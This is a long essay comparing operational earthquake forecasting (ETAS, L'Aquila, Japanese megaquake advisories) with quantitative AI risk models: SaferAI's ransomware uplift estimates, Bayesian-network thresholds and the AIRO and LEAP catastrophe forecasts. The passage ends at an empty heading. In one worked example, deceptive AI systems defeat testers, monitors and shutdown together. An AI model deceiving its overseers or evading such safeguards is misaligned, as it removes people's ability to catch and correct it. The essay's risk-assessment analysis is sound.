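A risk model can be useful even when its final number is doubtful. Critics disputed the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities, but the study found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a combination of minor faults and human mistakes.

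### Adapting the nuclear method to AI

Engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The network's workings are opaque and change with every round of training, and an advanced system might find ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

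The framework from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment replaces the list of components with a list of the AI system's "aspects". These are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors work through the whole list looking for sources of harm, which should reveal some they would miss if they started with widely discussed scenarios. They then trace how each source could lead to harm in society, and also trace back from the harm to whatever would make it possible.

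The assessors place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity rather than giving exact probabilities. Each band may cover a factor of ten. The assessors use reference examples to keep their choices consistent, and they write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the AI system.

An analyst could turn these results into a rough hazard curve by adding up the likelihoods of all the scenarios at or above each severity, without counting overlapping ones twice. The curve would have large steps, but it could separate a one-in-a-hundred danger from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand danger, which is about as much precision as the evidence could support. Choosing a band is still a judgment, though, and two careful assessors could easily end up several bands apart when nothing like the scenario has ever happened.

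### SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack

SaferAI, a non-profit organization in Paris, has published numbers for individual steps. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states. Each has the same structure:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine covers gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs get in through a flaw in the company's public-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The first set of estimates is for attacks in which the gangs get no useful help from AI.

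| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of reaching other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Five further technical steps have most likely values between 80% and 90%. Multiplying the most likely values for all nine steps gives a success rate of about 6%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would carry out roughly 130 successful attacks a year.

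The inputs mix data and guesswork. To reach ten gangs, the modellers started from about 700 criminal affiliates who use other groups' ransomware. They assumed that a third were ten-person teams and that 40% of those attacked companies of this size. They then used survey figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and the share that get in through a software flaw (29%). Their sources implied 150, 350 or 400 attempts a year, and they chose 200. A reader who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to change, which isn't possible with a bare p(doom).

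The modellers next estimated how much AI helps criminals. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts looked at test tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system able to solve them. Each expert gave about 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took so long that the modellers did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

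According to the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected loss fell in the other two, partly because the language model had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones. On the ransomware scenario, where the modellers could compare the two methods, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large when calculated from the human experts' estimates. The human experts' ranges also became more heavy-tailed as the imagined AI became more capable, so the estimates were least certain for the systems that will matter most. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

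These models give the expected loss per year and the experts' uncertainty about it, so even with perfect inputs they would not produce a hazard curve. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean $100 million every year, or $10 billion once a century. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss. They also suspect that the damage per attack has a heavy tail, which experts can't easily estimate by intuition, and recommend modelling it separately.

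The method has a more serious difficulty with disasters that have never happened. It starts with the present number of attacks and multiplies it by an estimate of how much AI would increase it. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the present number is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's general account of the approach, is meant to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. The starting number for an AI takeover is also zero, so experts would have to estimate the rate itself, not just the change in it.

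### A network for setting thresholds

Companies and governments have promised to act when an AI system becomes too dangerous, but they usually define the limit in words such as "meaningful uplift". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a Bayesian network that would calculate the probability that a system has crossed a defined level of risk. A high enough probability could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

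The network's inputs include test results, expert estimates and information about attackers and their targets. The paper's case study is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to obtain passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and send many more of them, but it can also help defenders filter them out. A network can include both effects, whereas SaferAI's first models left out how defenders would respond.

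The workshop paper notes that the arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network can't form a loop, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other over time. The probability tables also grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and for a new kind of attack, experts would have to supply nearly all of them.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

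All of these methods combine the probabilities of separate steps, and the result can be far less certain than any of those probabilities. Suppose a dangerous AI system exists and four safeguards could prevent a disaster. Testers might catch the system before release, monitors might notice what it does afterwards, its operators might shut it down, and outsiders might block its attacks. Suppose also that each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, a figure invented for this example. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%.

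Now suppose that each 10% is only a best guess, and that the true figure could plausibly be five times lower or higher, from 2% to 50%. If the errors in the four guesses are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the combined estimate will be uncertain by a factor of about 25 in each direction, from 0.0004% to 0.25%. But if the guesses are too optimistic about all four safeguards, the errors won't cancel, and the true combined figure could be as high as 6.25%. If they are too pessimistic about all four, it could be as low as 0.000016%, which is almost 400,000 times smaller than 6.25%.

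The ransomware model behaves in the same way. Setting every factor to its low value gives about one successful attack in 12 years, and setting them all to their high values gives about 8,500 a year. The modellers don't expect every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, so they run a simulation that draws many combinations of values. But they draw each combination from a single expert's estimates, to allow for experts who are optimistic or pessimistic about everything.

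A shared cause can upset the calculation even when every estimate is correct. Suppose that one dangerous AI system in ten is very good at deceiving people. Each of the four safeguards fails against such a system 82% of the time, and against any other system 2% of the time. On average each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, so an expert asked about them one by one would still say 10%. But the chance that all four fail is now

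0.1 × 0.82⁴ + 0.9 × 0.02⁴ ≈ 4.5%

which is about 450 times the 0.01% that comes from multiplying. Nearly all of the danger comes from the deceptive systems, and a model without a node for deception would leave it out.

SaferAI's models deal with part of this problem. They estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and they link the steps to the same test scores, so a more capable AI system can make several steps more likely to succeed at once. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. They consider this rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

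### What the workshop left unresolved

The researchers who led the work on the SaferAI models and the Bayesian-network proposal also co-wrote the workshop paper. They had reason to present these methods favourably, so the problems they admit deserve to be taken seriously.

One problem is that modellers can examine only a few scenarios in detail, and nobody has an objective test of whether they have chosen enough. If they add up the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, the total leaves out every other kind, including those nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many present estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but the company would need an upper bound to show that an AI system is safe.

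Seismologists have a partial answer to this problem that AI modellers lack. The Italian map covered the Paganica fault without a proper model of it, because its makers estimated the rate of earthquakes from the whole region's record, which included earthquakes on unmapped faults. An AI modeller can add "other causes" to the list but has no comparable record from which to estimate their rate. Wisakanto and colleagues sensibly advise leaving an ample margin for the unforeseeable, but its size is also a matter of judgment.

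The workshop participants recommended using several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten even though the same safeguard reduces the damage most in both. This approach resembles a seismologist's logic tree and has the same weakness, which is that all the models may omit the same thing. Using language models as experts could make this worse, because they are trained on much the same material. They would also be estimating the danger of systems like themselves.

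The other large problem is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues suggest weaker checks, such as varying an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. This tests whether a model is stable and shows where better evidence would help most, but a stable model can still be wrong.

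Researchers can also test single steps. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task, such as a hacking challenge, with that of novices without access. If the experts had estimated that AI would double the success rate and the study found that it rose fivefold, the modellers could correct the estimate. But nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack another state's secrets, or any trial with an AI system that does not exist yet.

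## How earthquake probabilities are updated from day to day

In March 2009, Italy's long-term hazard map did not reflect the tremors at L'Aquila. To take the tremors into account, seismologists need a model that recalculates earthquake probabilities after each earthquake.

### Why earthquakes cluster

When a fault slips, it permanently deforms the rock around it, which adds stress to some nearby faults and relieves stress on others. Its seismic waves can also jolt a distant fault that was already close to slipping. The magnitude 9.2 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 added stress to the plate boundary south of its epicentre, and three months later a magnitude 8.7 earthquake struck there, near the island of Nias.

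Seismologists had anticipated the Nias earthquake by calculating the change in stress, but such calculations are often less successful. Jordan and colleagues cite a worldwide study in which only 61% of triggered earthquakes happened where the calculated stress had risen. The calculation also requires details of the first rupture that seismologists may not have for several days. They therefore base short-term forecasts mostly on the statistics of past aftershocks.

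The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in 1894 that aftershocks die away in a regular pattern. In its modern form, the Omori-Utsu law is

n(t) = A / (t + c)^p

where n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day and t is the number of days since the main shock. A is larger for larger main shocks. The constant c, usually a small fraction of a day, prevents the formula from giving an infinite rate at the first instant. The exponent p is usually close to 1, so the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day, and the rate after a hundred days is about a hundredth. Aftershocks therefore become rarer quickly at first and then very slowly.

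### The ETAS formula

The Omori-Utsu law needs a main shock, but nobody knows during a sequence of earthquakes whether the largest one has already happened. The ETAS model avoids this problem by treating all earthquakes alike. Each one can trigger others, including larger ones, and those can trigger more. The expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

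- μ is the background rate, meaning earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.
- Σᵢ means "add up over all earthquakes before time t". Earthquake i had magnitude Mᵢ and happened at time tᵢ.
- M₀ is the smallest magnitude the model counts.
- K is the overall strength of triggering, and α is how quickly that strength grows with magnitude. When α is 1, an earthquake triggers ten times as many others as one that is a magnitude smaller.
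- c and p have the same meaning as in the Omori-Utsu law.

Suppose a small area normally has one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more every 100 days, so μ is 0.01 a day. If the Gutenberg-Richter law holds with b = 1, one in a thousand of these reaches magnitude 6, which is about one every 270 years. Let the other parameters have the invented but fairly realistic values M₀ = 3, K = 0.01, α = 1, c = 0.05 days and p = 1. A magnitude 5 earthquake then adds 0.01 × 10² / (t + 0.05) = 1 / (t + 0.05) to the daily rate.

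| 24-hour period | Expected earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more | Chance of magnitude 6 or more | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the magnitude 5 shock | 0.01 | 0.001% | 1 |
| starting right after it | 3.1 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| starting 1 day after | 0.68 | 0.07% | about 70 |
| starting 10 days after | 0.10 | 0.01% | about 10 |
| starting 100 days after | 0.02 | 0.002% | 2 |

The table includes only the effect of the magnitude 5 shock, but aftershocks also raise the probability. A magnitude 4 aftershock on the tenth day, for example, would raise the gain for the next 24 hours from about 10 to about 40. A long series of tremors can therefore keep the probability above normal for months. Even so, the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake in the week after the magnitude 5 shock is only about 0.5%.

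A working ETAS model also includes distance, since earthquakes mostly trigger others nearby. Seismologists fit all the constants to a catalogue of past earthquakes, and the fit can go wrong if the catalogue has no large ones. *Short-term earthquake forecasting experiment* (Murru, Zhuang and colleagues, 2014) tested two versions of ETAS on the L'Aquila sequence. Both did better than a model based only on closeness to past earthquakes. But their training catalogue, from April 2005 to March 2009, contained nothing close to magnitude 6.3, so the fitted α in one version was too low and that version forecast too few aftershocks.

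### What the models gave for L'Aquila

Seismologists later calculated the probabilities ETAS would have given for L'Aquila just before the earthquake. Across about 3,600 square kilometres around the earthquake's starting point, the probability of an earthquake that size was 5 to 25 times the long-term forecast, a ratio called the probability gain. Within the roughly 100 square kilometres where the tremors had occurred, the gain was about 100. It was lower across the larger area because much of that ground had been quiet, so a probability gain is hard to interpret without knowing the area it covers.

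Even with a gain of 100, the probability for that day was far below 1%. Jordan and colleagues put the average time between ruptures on the region's more active faults at 500 to 2,000 years. An earthquake that happens once in 1,000 years has a chance of about 0.0003% on any given day, and a hundredfold increase brings this to 0.03%. On average, the earthquake would come on about one in every 3,300 days with that probability.

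Another method counts how often small earthquakes have come shortly before large ones nearby, without assuming that foreshocks are ordinary earthquakes that happen to trigger a larger one. For L'Aquila it gives a probability of about 0.8% over three days, roughly eight to ten times the ETAS estimate. The difference could mean that foreshocks carry information that ETAS misses, but the commissioners considered it only marginally significant because both estimates are so uncertain. Italy's record also gives little reason to think foreshocks are special. Of 26 large Italian earthquakes in 60 years, six (23%) had a foreshock of magnitude 4.0 to 5.4 within three days and 10 km, close to the 24% expected under ETAS.

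ETAS helps little when a large earthquake comes without earlier tremors. An ETAS model would have given a gain of at least 10 for only ten of 33 Italian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 1990 and 2006.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that earthquake probabilities can change by orders of magnitude in the short term but typically stay below 1% a day. They say that turning such forecasts into decisions is difficult. People need to know both the size of the increase and the resulting probability, because someone who hears only that the danger has risen a hundredfold may panic, and someone who hears only "0.03%" may ignore it.

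### Probabilities that depend on the last rupture

In ETAS, a recent earthquake makes another one more likely. Over decades or centuries the reverse may be true, because a fault that has just released its strain needs time to rebuild it. Renewal models use this idea. If F(t) is the share of intervals between earthquakes that are shorter than t years, then the chance of an earthquake in the next T years is

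P = (F(t + T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

where t is now the number of years since the last one. The formula divides by 1 − F(t) because the fault has already gone t years without an earthquake.

Parkfield shows how much the time since the last earthquake can change a forecast. Suppose the intervals there follow a bell curve with an average of 22 years and a standard deviation of 4.4 years. In 1971, five years after the last earthquake, the chance of another within five years was 0.3%. By 1988 it was 74%. A time-independent forecast would have given 20% in both years. The next earthquake came in 2004, so the renewal model's extra information was misleading.

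California's working groups on earthquake probabilities have nevertheless used the date of the last rupture in their forecasts for the San Andreas fault since 1988. They generally assume much less regular intervals than the Parkfield forecasters did, so the date changes their probabilities less. In their model UCERF2, using the date raises the probability by up to a factor of two on sections that have gone about the average interval or longer without a rupture. The Coachella section, at the fault's southern end, last ruptured around 1680. UCERF2 gives it about a 24% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in 30 years, 1.7 times the probability calculated without the date.

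The evidence is weaker for renewal models than for clustering. Around the Pacific, sections of plate boundary that had recently had a large earthquake were more likely to have another than sections that seemed overdue. Renewal models also assume that earthquakes are more evenly spaced than chance would produce, while ETAS assumes they are more bunched. Both could be right over different periods, but the commissioners found that neither works well for forecasts of months to a few years.

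A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges gives the San Francisco Bay region a 72% chance of a major, damaging earthquake. Spread over 30 years at a constant rate, that would be about 0.01% a day.

### What the commission recommended

In March 2009, while the tremors at L'Aquila continued, more than 50 small earthquakes occurred near Bombay Beach, California, within a few kilometres of the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The largest, of magnitude 4.8, struck on 24 March. Three and a half hours later, the state's council of earthquake experts met by telephone. They told emergency officials that the chance of a major earthquake on the fault might have risen to between 1 and 5% over the next several days, and that it would fall quickly. The usual chance was about 0.003% a day, so this would be a gain of a factor of about 100 to 500. No larger earthquake followed.

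The Californian experts had given officials a probability, a fault and a period, none of which the experts in L'Aquila provided a week later. But California's procedure was slow and inconsistent. The advisory took a day to reach the emergency agency's offices in southern California. The state had issued a public advisory after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake near Bombay Beach in 2001 but not in 2009, although the 2009 earthquake was larger and closer to the fault.

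The commission recommended that Italy replace this improvisation with a routine. The civil protection department should begin by forecasting aftershocks, where the statistics are strongest, and then support forecasting methods that use any change in earthquake activity. Agencies would have to share their measurements faster, and an independent panel of experts would meet regularly, not just in emergencies, to judge the forecasts and any amateur predictions. Officials should decide before a crisis what actions to take at different probabilities.

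The commissioners wanted forecasters to test every model continuously against new earthquakes and to keep short-term forecasts consistent with the long-term hazard map. If the daily probabilities added up to far more earthquakes over a century than the map implied, the forecasts, the map or both would be wrong. The commissioners also wanted the public to have direct access to regular, authoritative forecasts. They did not intend forecasts to replace safe construction, which they still considered the most effective protection. At the time, none of the six countries they surveyed had a regularly updated forecast for its whole territory.

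### Forecasting systems in Italy, the United States and New Zealand

Italy had its first official operational earthquake forecasting system by 2014, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014). The national geophysics institute runs several clustering models, combines them into weekly probabilities, and updates these at least daily. It initially gave the probabilities to the civil protection department rather than the public, so the system met the commission's scientific recommendations before its recommendation to be open.

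From 2005, the US Geological Survey (USGS) ran a public website that recalculated the chance of strong shaking in California every hour, on a grid of 10 km squares. Small earthquakes often raised the local probability by a factor of 10 to 100, and major ones could raise it a thousandfold. After the magnitude 5.4 Chino Hills earthquake near Los Angeles in July 2008, the area with at least ten times the usual probability shrank noticeably within three days. California's seismic network also began automatically posting forecasts after every earthquake above magnitude 5. These gave the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more and the number of smaller ones expected in the next week. The USGS has since extended aftershock forecasts to the rest of the country.

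The New Zealand research institute GNS Science published aftershock probabilities during the Canterbury earthquakes, which began in 2010. Its longer-term forecasts informed the rules for rebuilding Christchurch, where aftershocks would add to the hazard for years.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan issued its first megaquake advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, near the western end of the Nankai Trough. No megaquake had occurred when officials withdrew the special call for caution a week later. According to a Japanese presentation on OceanExpert, the Japan Meteorological Agency convenes an expert committee when something unusual happens along the trough. The committee may conclude that the possibility of a megaquake is "relatively higher than usual". People should then check their preparations and be ready to leave at once if the ground shakes.

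Wording like "relatively higher than usual" caused trouble at L'Aquila because it gives neither the usual probability nor the new one. South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) reports the government's estimate of the chance of a Nankai megaquake in 30 years as 60 to 90% or higher. At a constant rate, 60 to 90% in 30 years is about 0.06 to 0.15% a week. Readers can therefore roughly estimate the usual probability, but not how much it has risen.

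An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more near the Japan and Chishima trenches triggers an advisory for Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast. According to the disaster information site Safety Tips, the chance of a megaquake in the following seven days is about 1%, based on past statistics. A leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office lists two precedents: a magnitude 8.5 earthquake in 1963 that struck about 18 hours after one of magnitude 7.0, and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, which came two days after one of magnitude 7.3.

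The agency issued this advisory at 2 a.m. on 9 December 2025 (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*). No major earthquake followed (CFJC Today). The agency issued a second advisory on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off Sanriku. Officials put the chance of a megaquake in the next week or so at 1%, compared with the usual 0.1% (PBS, *After a 7.7-magnitude quake, Japan warns of slightly higher risk*, 2026). They stressed that this was not a prediction and asked people to carry on with their daily lives (Salina Post, *Japan warns of increased risk of mega-quake after a 7.7-magnitude one*, 2026).

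The advisory covered 182 cities, towns and villages. Officials lifted it after a week (Adnkronos' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*, 2026) but still asked residents to prepare for a megaquake. That request made sense because, under the Omori-Utsu law, the probability would have been falling since the first hour but would have stayed slightly raised for months.

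A fixed 1% is easy to remember but leaves out much of what ETAS can take into account. If α is 1, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake triggers about five times as many others as one of magnitude 7.0, yet both lead to the same figure. The figure also doesn't apply to earthquakes just below the threshold, although one of magnitude 6.9 triggers about 80% as many others as one of 7.0. *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* (2026), also from the research headquarters, lists earthquakes of magnitude 6.9 and 6.7 in the same area during the preceding months, neither of which reached the threshold.

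After most other earthquakes, Japanese officials still describe the danger in words. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in south-western Japan, on 28 July 2026, the agency warned that shocks of similar size could follow within a week, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese embassy in Japan urges citizens to remain vigilant against earthquake risks* (2026). The agency adopted the word "similar" because of what happened in the same prefecture in April 2016, when it warned of aftershocks following a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. Most people assume aftershocks will be smaller, but a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck 28 hours later.

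In the most recent case, on 8 November 2026, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake injured 22 people in central Japan. Experts considered it very unlikely to trigger a Nankai megaquake immediately, but said equally strong local shaking was possible within a week (林, *日本中部規模5.7地震 愛知縣震度達5強近30年首見*, 2026).

### Should anyone act on a probability below 1%?

The Canadian seismologists Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued in 2014 that earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate from day to day or week to week. A large earthquake can come without foreshocks, and strengthening a house takes more than a week. Wang later described a typical short-term increase as a change from "practically impossible" to "extremely unlikely". This fairly describes L'Aquila, where the daily chance may have risen from about 0.0003% to 0.03%. If people learn to prepare only when the forecast rises, they will be less prepared for the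 many earthquakes that come when the forecast is low.

Seismologists who run an alarm-based prediction system in Italy had criticized the commission in 2012 for a different reason. They doubted that anyone could validate such small probabilities for destructive earthquakes. Most successful tests of ETAS involve aftershocks and moderate earthquakes, so they are weak evidence of how well it forecasts destructive ones. The seismologists asked how long it would take to tell a daily probability of 1 in 1,000 at one place from zero. It would take about 3,000 days, or eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one earthquake. For 1 in 20,000, it would take 164 years. Forecasters can shorten the wait by combining data from many places, but that doesn't test the probability for any particular town.

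These critics also argued, less convincingly, that a forecast becomes useful only when an official turns it into an alarm by setting a threshold. People who know the probability can set their own thresholds. The critics' own system declares "times of increased probability" over large areas and updates them every two months. It missed the L'Aquila earthquake, whose epicentre was about 10 km outside the area under alarm. A method with such a boundary treats neighbouring towns on either side of it very differently, even if the danger in them is almost the same.

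Thomas Jordan, who had led the commission, and three colleagues answered critics of OEF in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (2014). They point out that people and organizations have to make decisions even without reliable predictions. They ask forecasters to publish the chance of strong shaking as well as the chance of a rupture, both alongside the long-term hazard. A family would then see the daily change as an addition to a danger that is always there, which partly answers Wang and Rogers.

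Jordan and his co-authors also thought that people who expected the public to panic, or to tire of repeated forecasts, underestimated the public's ability to find reliable sources and decide for themselves. They concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option". Wang and Rogers are right that daily forecasts should not determine how well a town builds or whether a family keeps supplies. But some precautions, such as checking an evacuation route or keeping shoes by the bed, are easy enough to take for a week, and Japan asks for similar ones.

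The critics' doubts about validation are harder to answer, since reasonable models gave probabilities for L'Aquila that differed by a factor of eight to ten. But saying nothing was not a realistic option there, because the tremors had already frightened people and officials were determined to say something.

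## How an AI hazard estimate could change with capabilities and human choices

Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard for which AI models do all of the forecasting. It is the closest thing there is to a regularly updated forecast of AI hazard. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the dashboard's first results, from 10 September 2026.

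The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models once a week. It uses the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, with only one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short justification. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median, which is halfway between the middle two.

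AIRO's main event is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within periods ranging from six months to the rest of the century. AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, at several levels of severity. Deaths, illness and economic damage can each count towards a level, with 100,000 deaths treated as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. These levels bring AIRO closer to a hazard curve than any p(doom) is, although the curve would combine deaths and money at a conventional rate.

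The institute also put a similar question to its human panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in May and June 2026.

| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | AIRO median, 10 September 2026 | LEAP median expert, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| by the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| by the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| by the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

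The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. So three of the models roughly agreed, while Opus 5 was far below them and close to the human experts.

All of these forecasts specify an event and a deadline, unlike most p(doom) figures. However, the institute's launch post misdescribes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. His figure had no time period and was not limited to extinction.

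### Yearly rates from the published figures

The probabilities in the table are cumulative, so the figure for 2050 includes the danger before 2030. The average hazard rate between two dates is

λ = (ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)) / (t₂ − t₁)

where P₁ is the probability of a catastrophe by the earlier date t₁, and P₂ is the probability by the later date t₂. For AIRO's forecasts from the end of 2030 to the end of 2050, this gives (−0.0047 + 0.0619) / 20, or about 0.29% a year.

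| Period | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| from the forecast to the end of 2030 | 0.11% a year | 0.07% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% a year | 0.09% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% a year | 0.06% a year |

The experts' rate hardly changes over the century, while AIRO's nearly triples after 2030 and then halves. AIRO's rate also rises steeply before 2030, from 0.01% in the first year to an implied average of 0.14% a year between September 2027 and the end of 2030. This early rise could reflect the models' forecast of much more dangerous AI systems within a few years, or 0.01% could just be a convenient small number.

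At these rates, AIRO puts the chance of a catastrophe by September 2036 at about 2%. Hubinger gave more than 10% over the same ten years for a worse event, the death of everybody, which would also meet AIRO's threshold of killing a tenth of humanity.

These rates are only a rough guide, because the institute takes a separate median for each date. Suppose three models give 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% for 2030 and, in the same order, 10%, 1% and 3% for 2050. The medians are 0.5% and 3%, which suggests an increase of 2.5 percentage points. But the increases in the individual forecasts are 9.9, 0.5 and 1 points, none of which is close to 2.5. It is better to calculate the rates for each model first and then take their median. Anyone can do this, because AIRO publishes the separate forecasts.

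The same problem affects comparisons between causes. AIRO's median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%, but subtracting the 6% for AI doesn't necessarily give the median for everything else. In LEAP, the institute avoided this mistake by calculating AI's share of the risk for each expert before taking the median.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. When the probabilities are converted to rates, the smaller disaster is about 48 times as frequent as the one that kills a tenth of humanity. The larger disaster's death threshold is more than ten million times higher, so the frequency falls by a factor of only about 1.7 for each tenfold increase in deaths.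 If the smaller event is more likely to qualify through economic damage, and the $100 billion is converted to deaths at AIRO's price per death, the factor is about 2.5.

Either figure implies an extremely heavy tail. The experts may believe in one, but more likely they estimated the two events separately, without checking what their answers implied about events of intermediate size.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

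AIRO also makes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of a catastrophe if something else happens first. On 10 September the models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index six months later was 176. Each model then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which left only a 25% chance of a higher score. Under this assumption, each model's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose, with a combined factor of 1.42 for the four models. That factor would raise the median probability from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

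The factor of 1.42 resembles a small probability gain in seismology, but it comes from models' judgments about a score nobody has yet achieved. Readers have no formula to check. Seismologists calculate the gain in an ETAS forecast by entering past earthquakes into a published formula, so anyone with the same catalogue and constants can repeat the calculation.

An unconditional forecast has to average over everything that might happen, so if high scores raise the probability, low scores must reduce it. When the actual score is known in March 2027, readers can compare the change in AIRO's forecast with the change the models predicted, although other news will also have affected the forecast.

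AI models may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested this about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional forecasts and seemed to partly misunderstand the task. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

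A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a government about what to do. Suppose that fierce competition makes companies both build better models and skimp on safety. High scores would then go with high danger, but a rule that held scores down without reducing competition might not reduce the danger much. The government needs a causal forecast, which gives the effect of changing one thing while leaving the rest alone. Alexander describes how the institute is studying the difference between the two kinds of forecast with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can do what is impossible in the real world: reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

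LEAP's experts considered much larger differences in AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

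The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

The figures here are also separate medians, so they may not be consistent with one another. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the middle row would have to be an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of each. The 2030 and 2050 figures imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress, but the 2100 figures imply 38%, so no single forecaster could consistently hold all nine numbers.

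In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Testers can check this condition more directly than "rapid progress", but the size of the increase in risk is still a matter of expert judgment.

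### Forecasters made by the companies they assess

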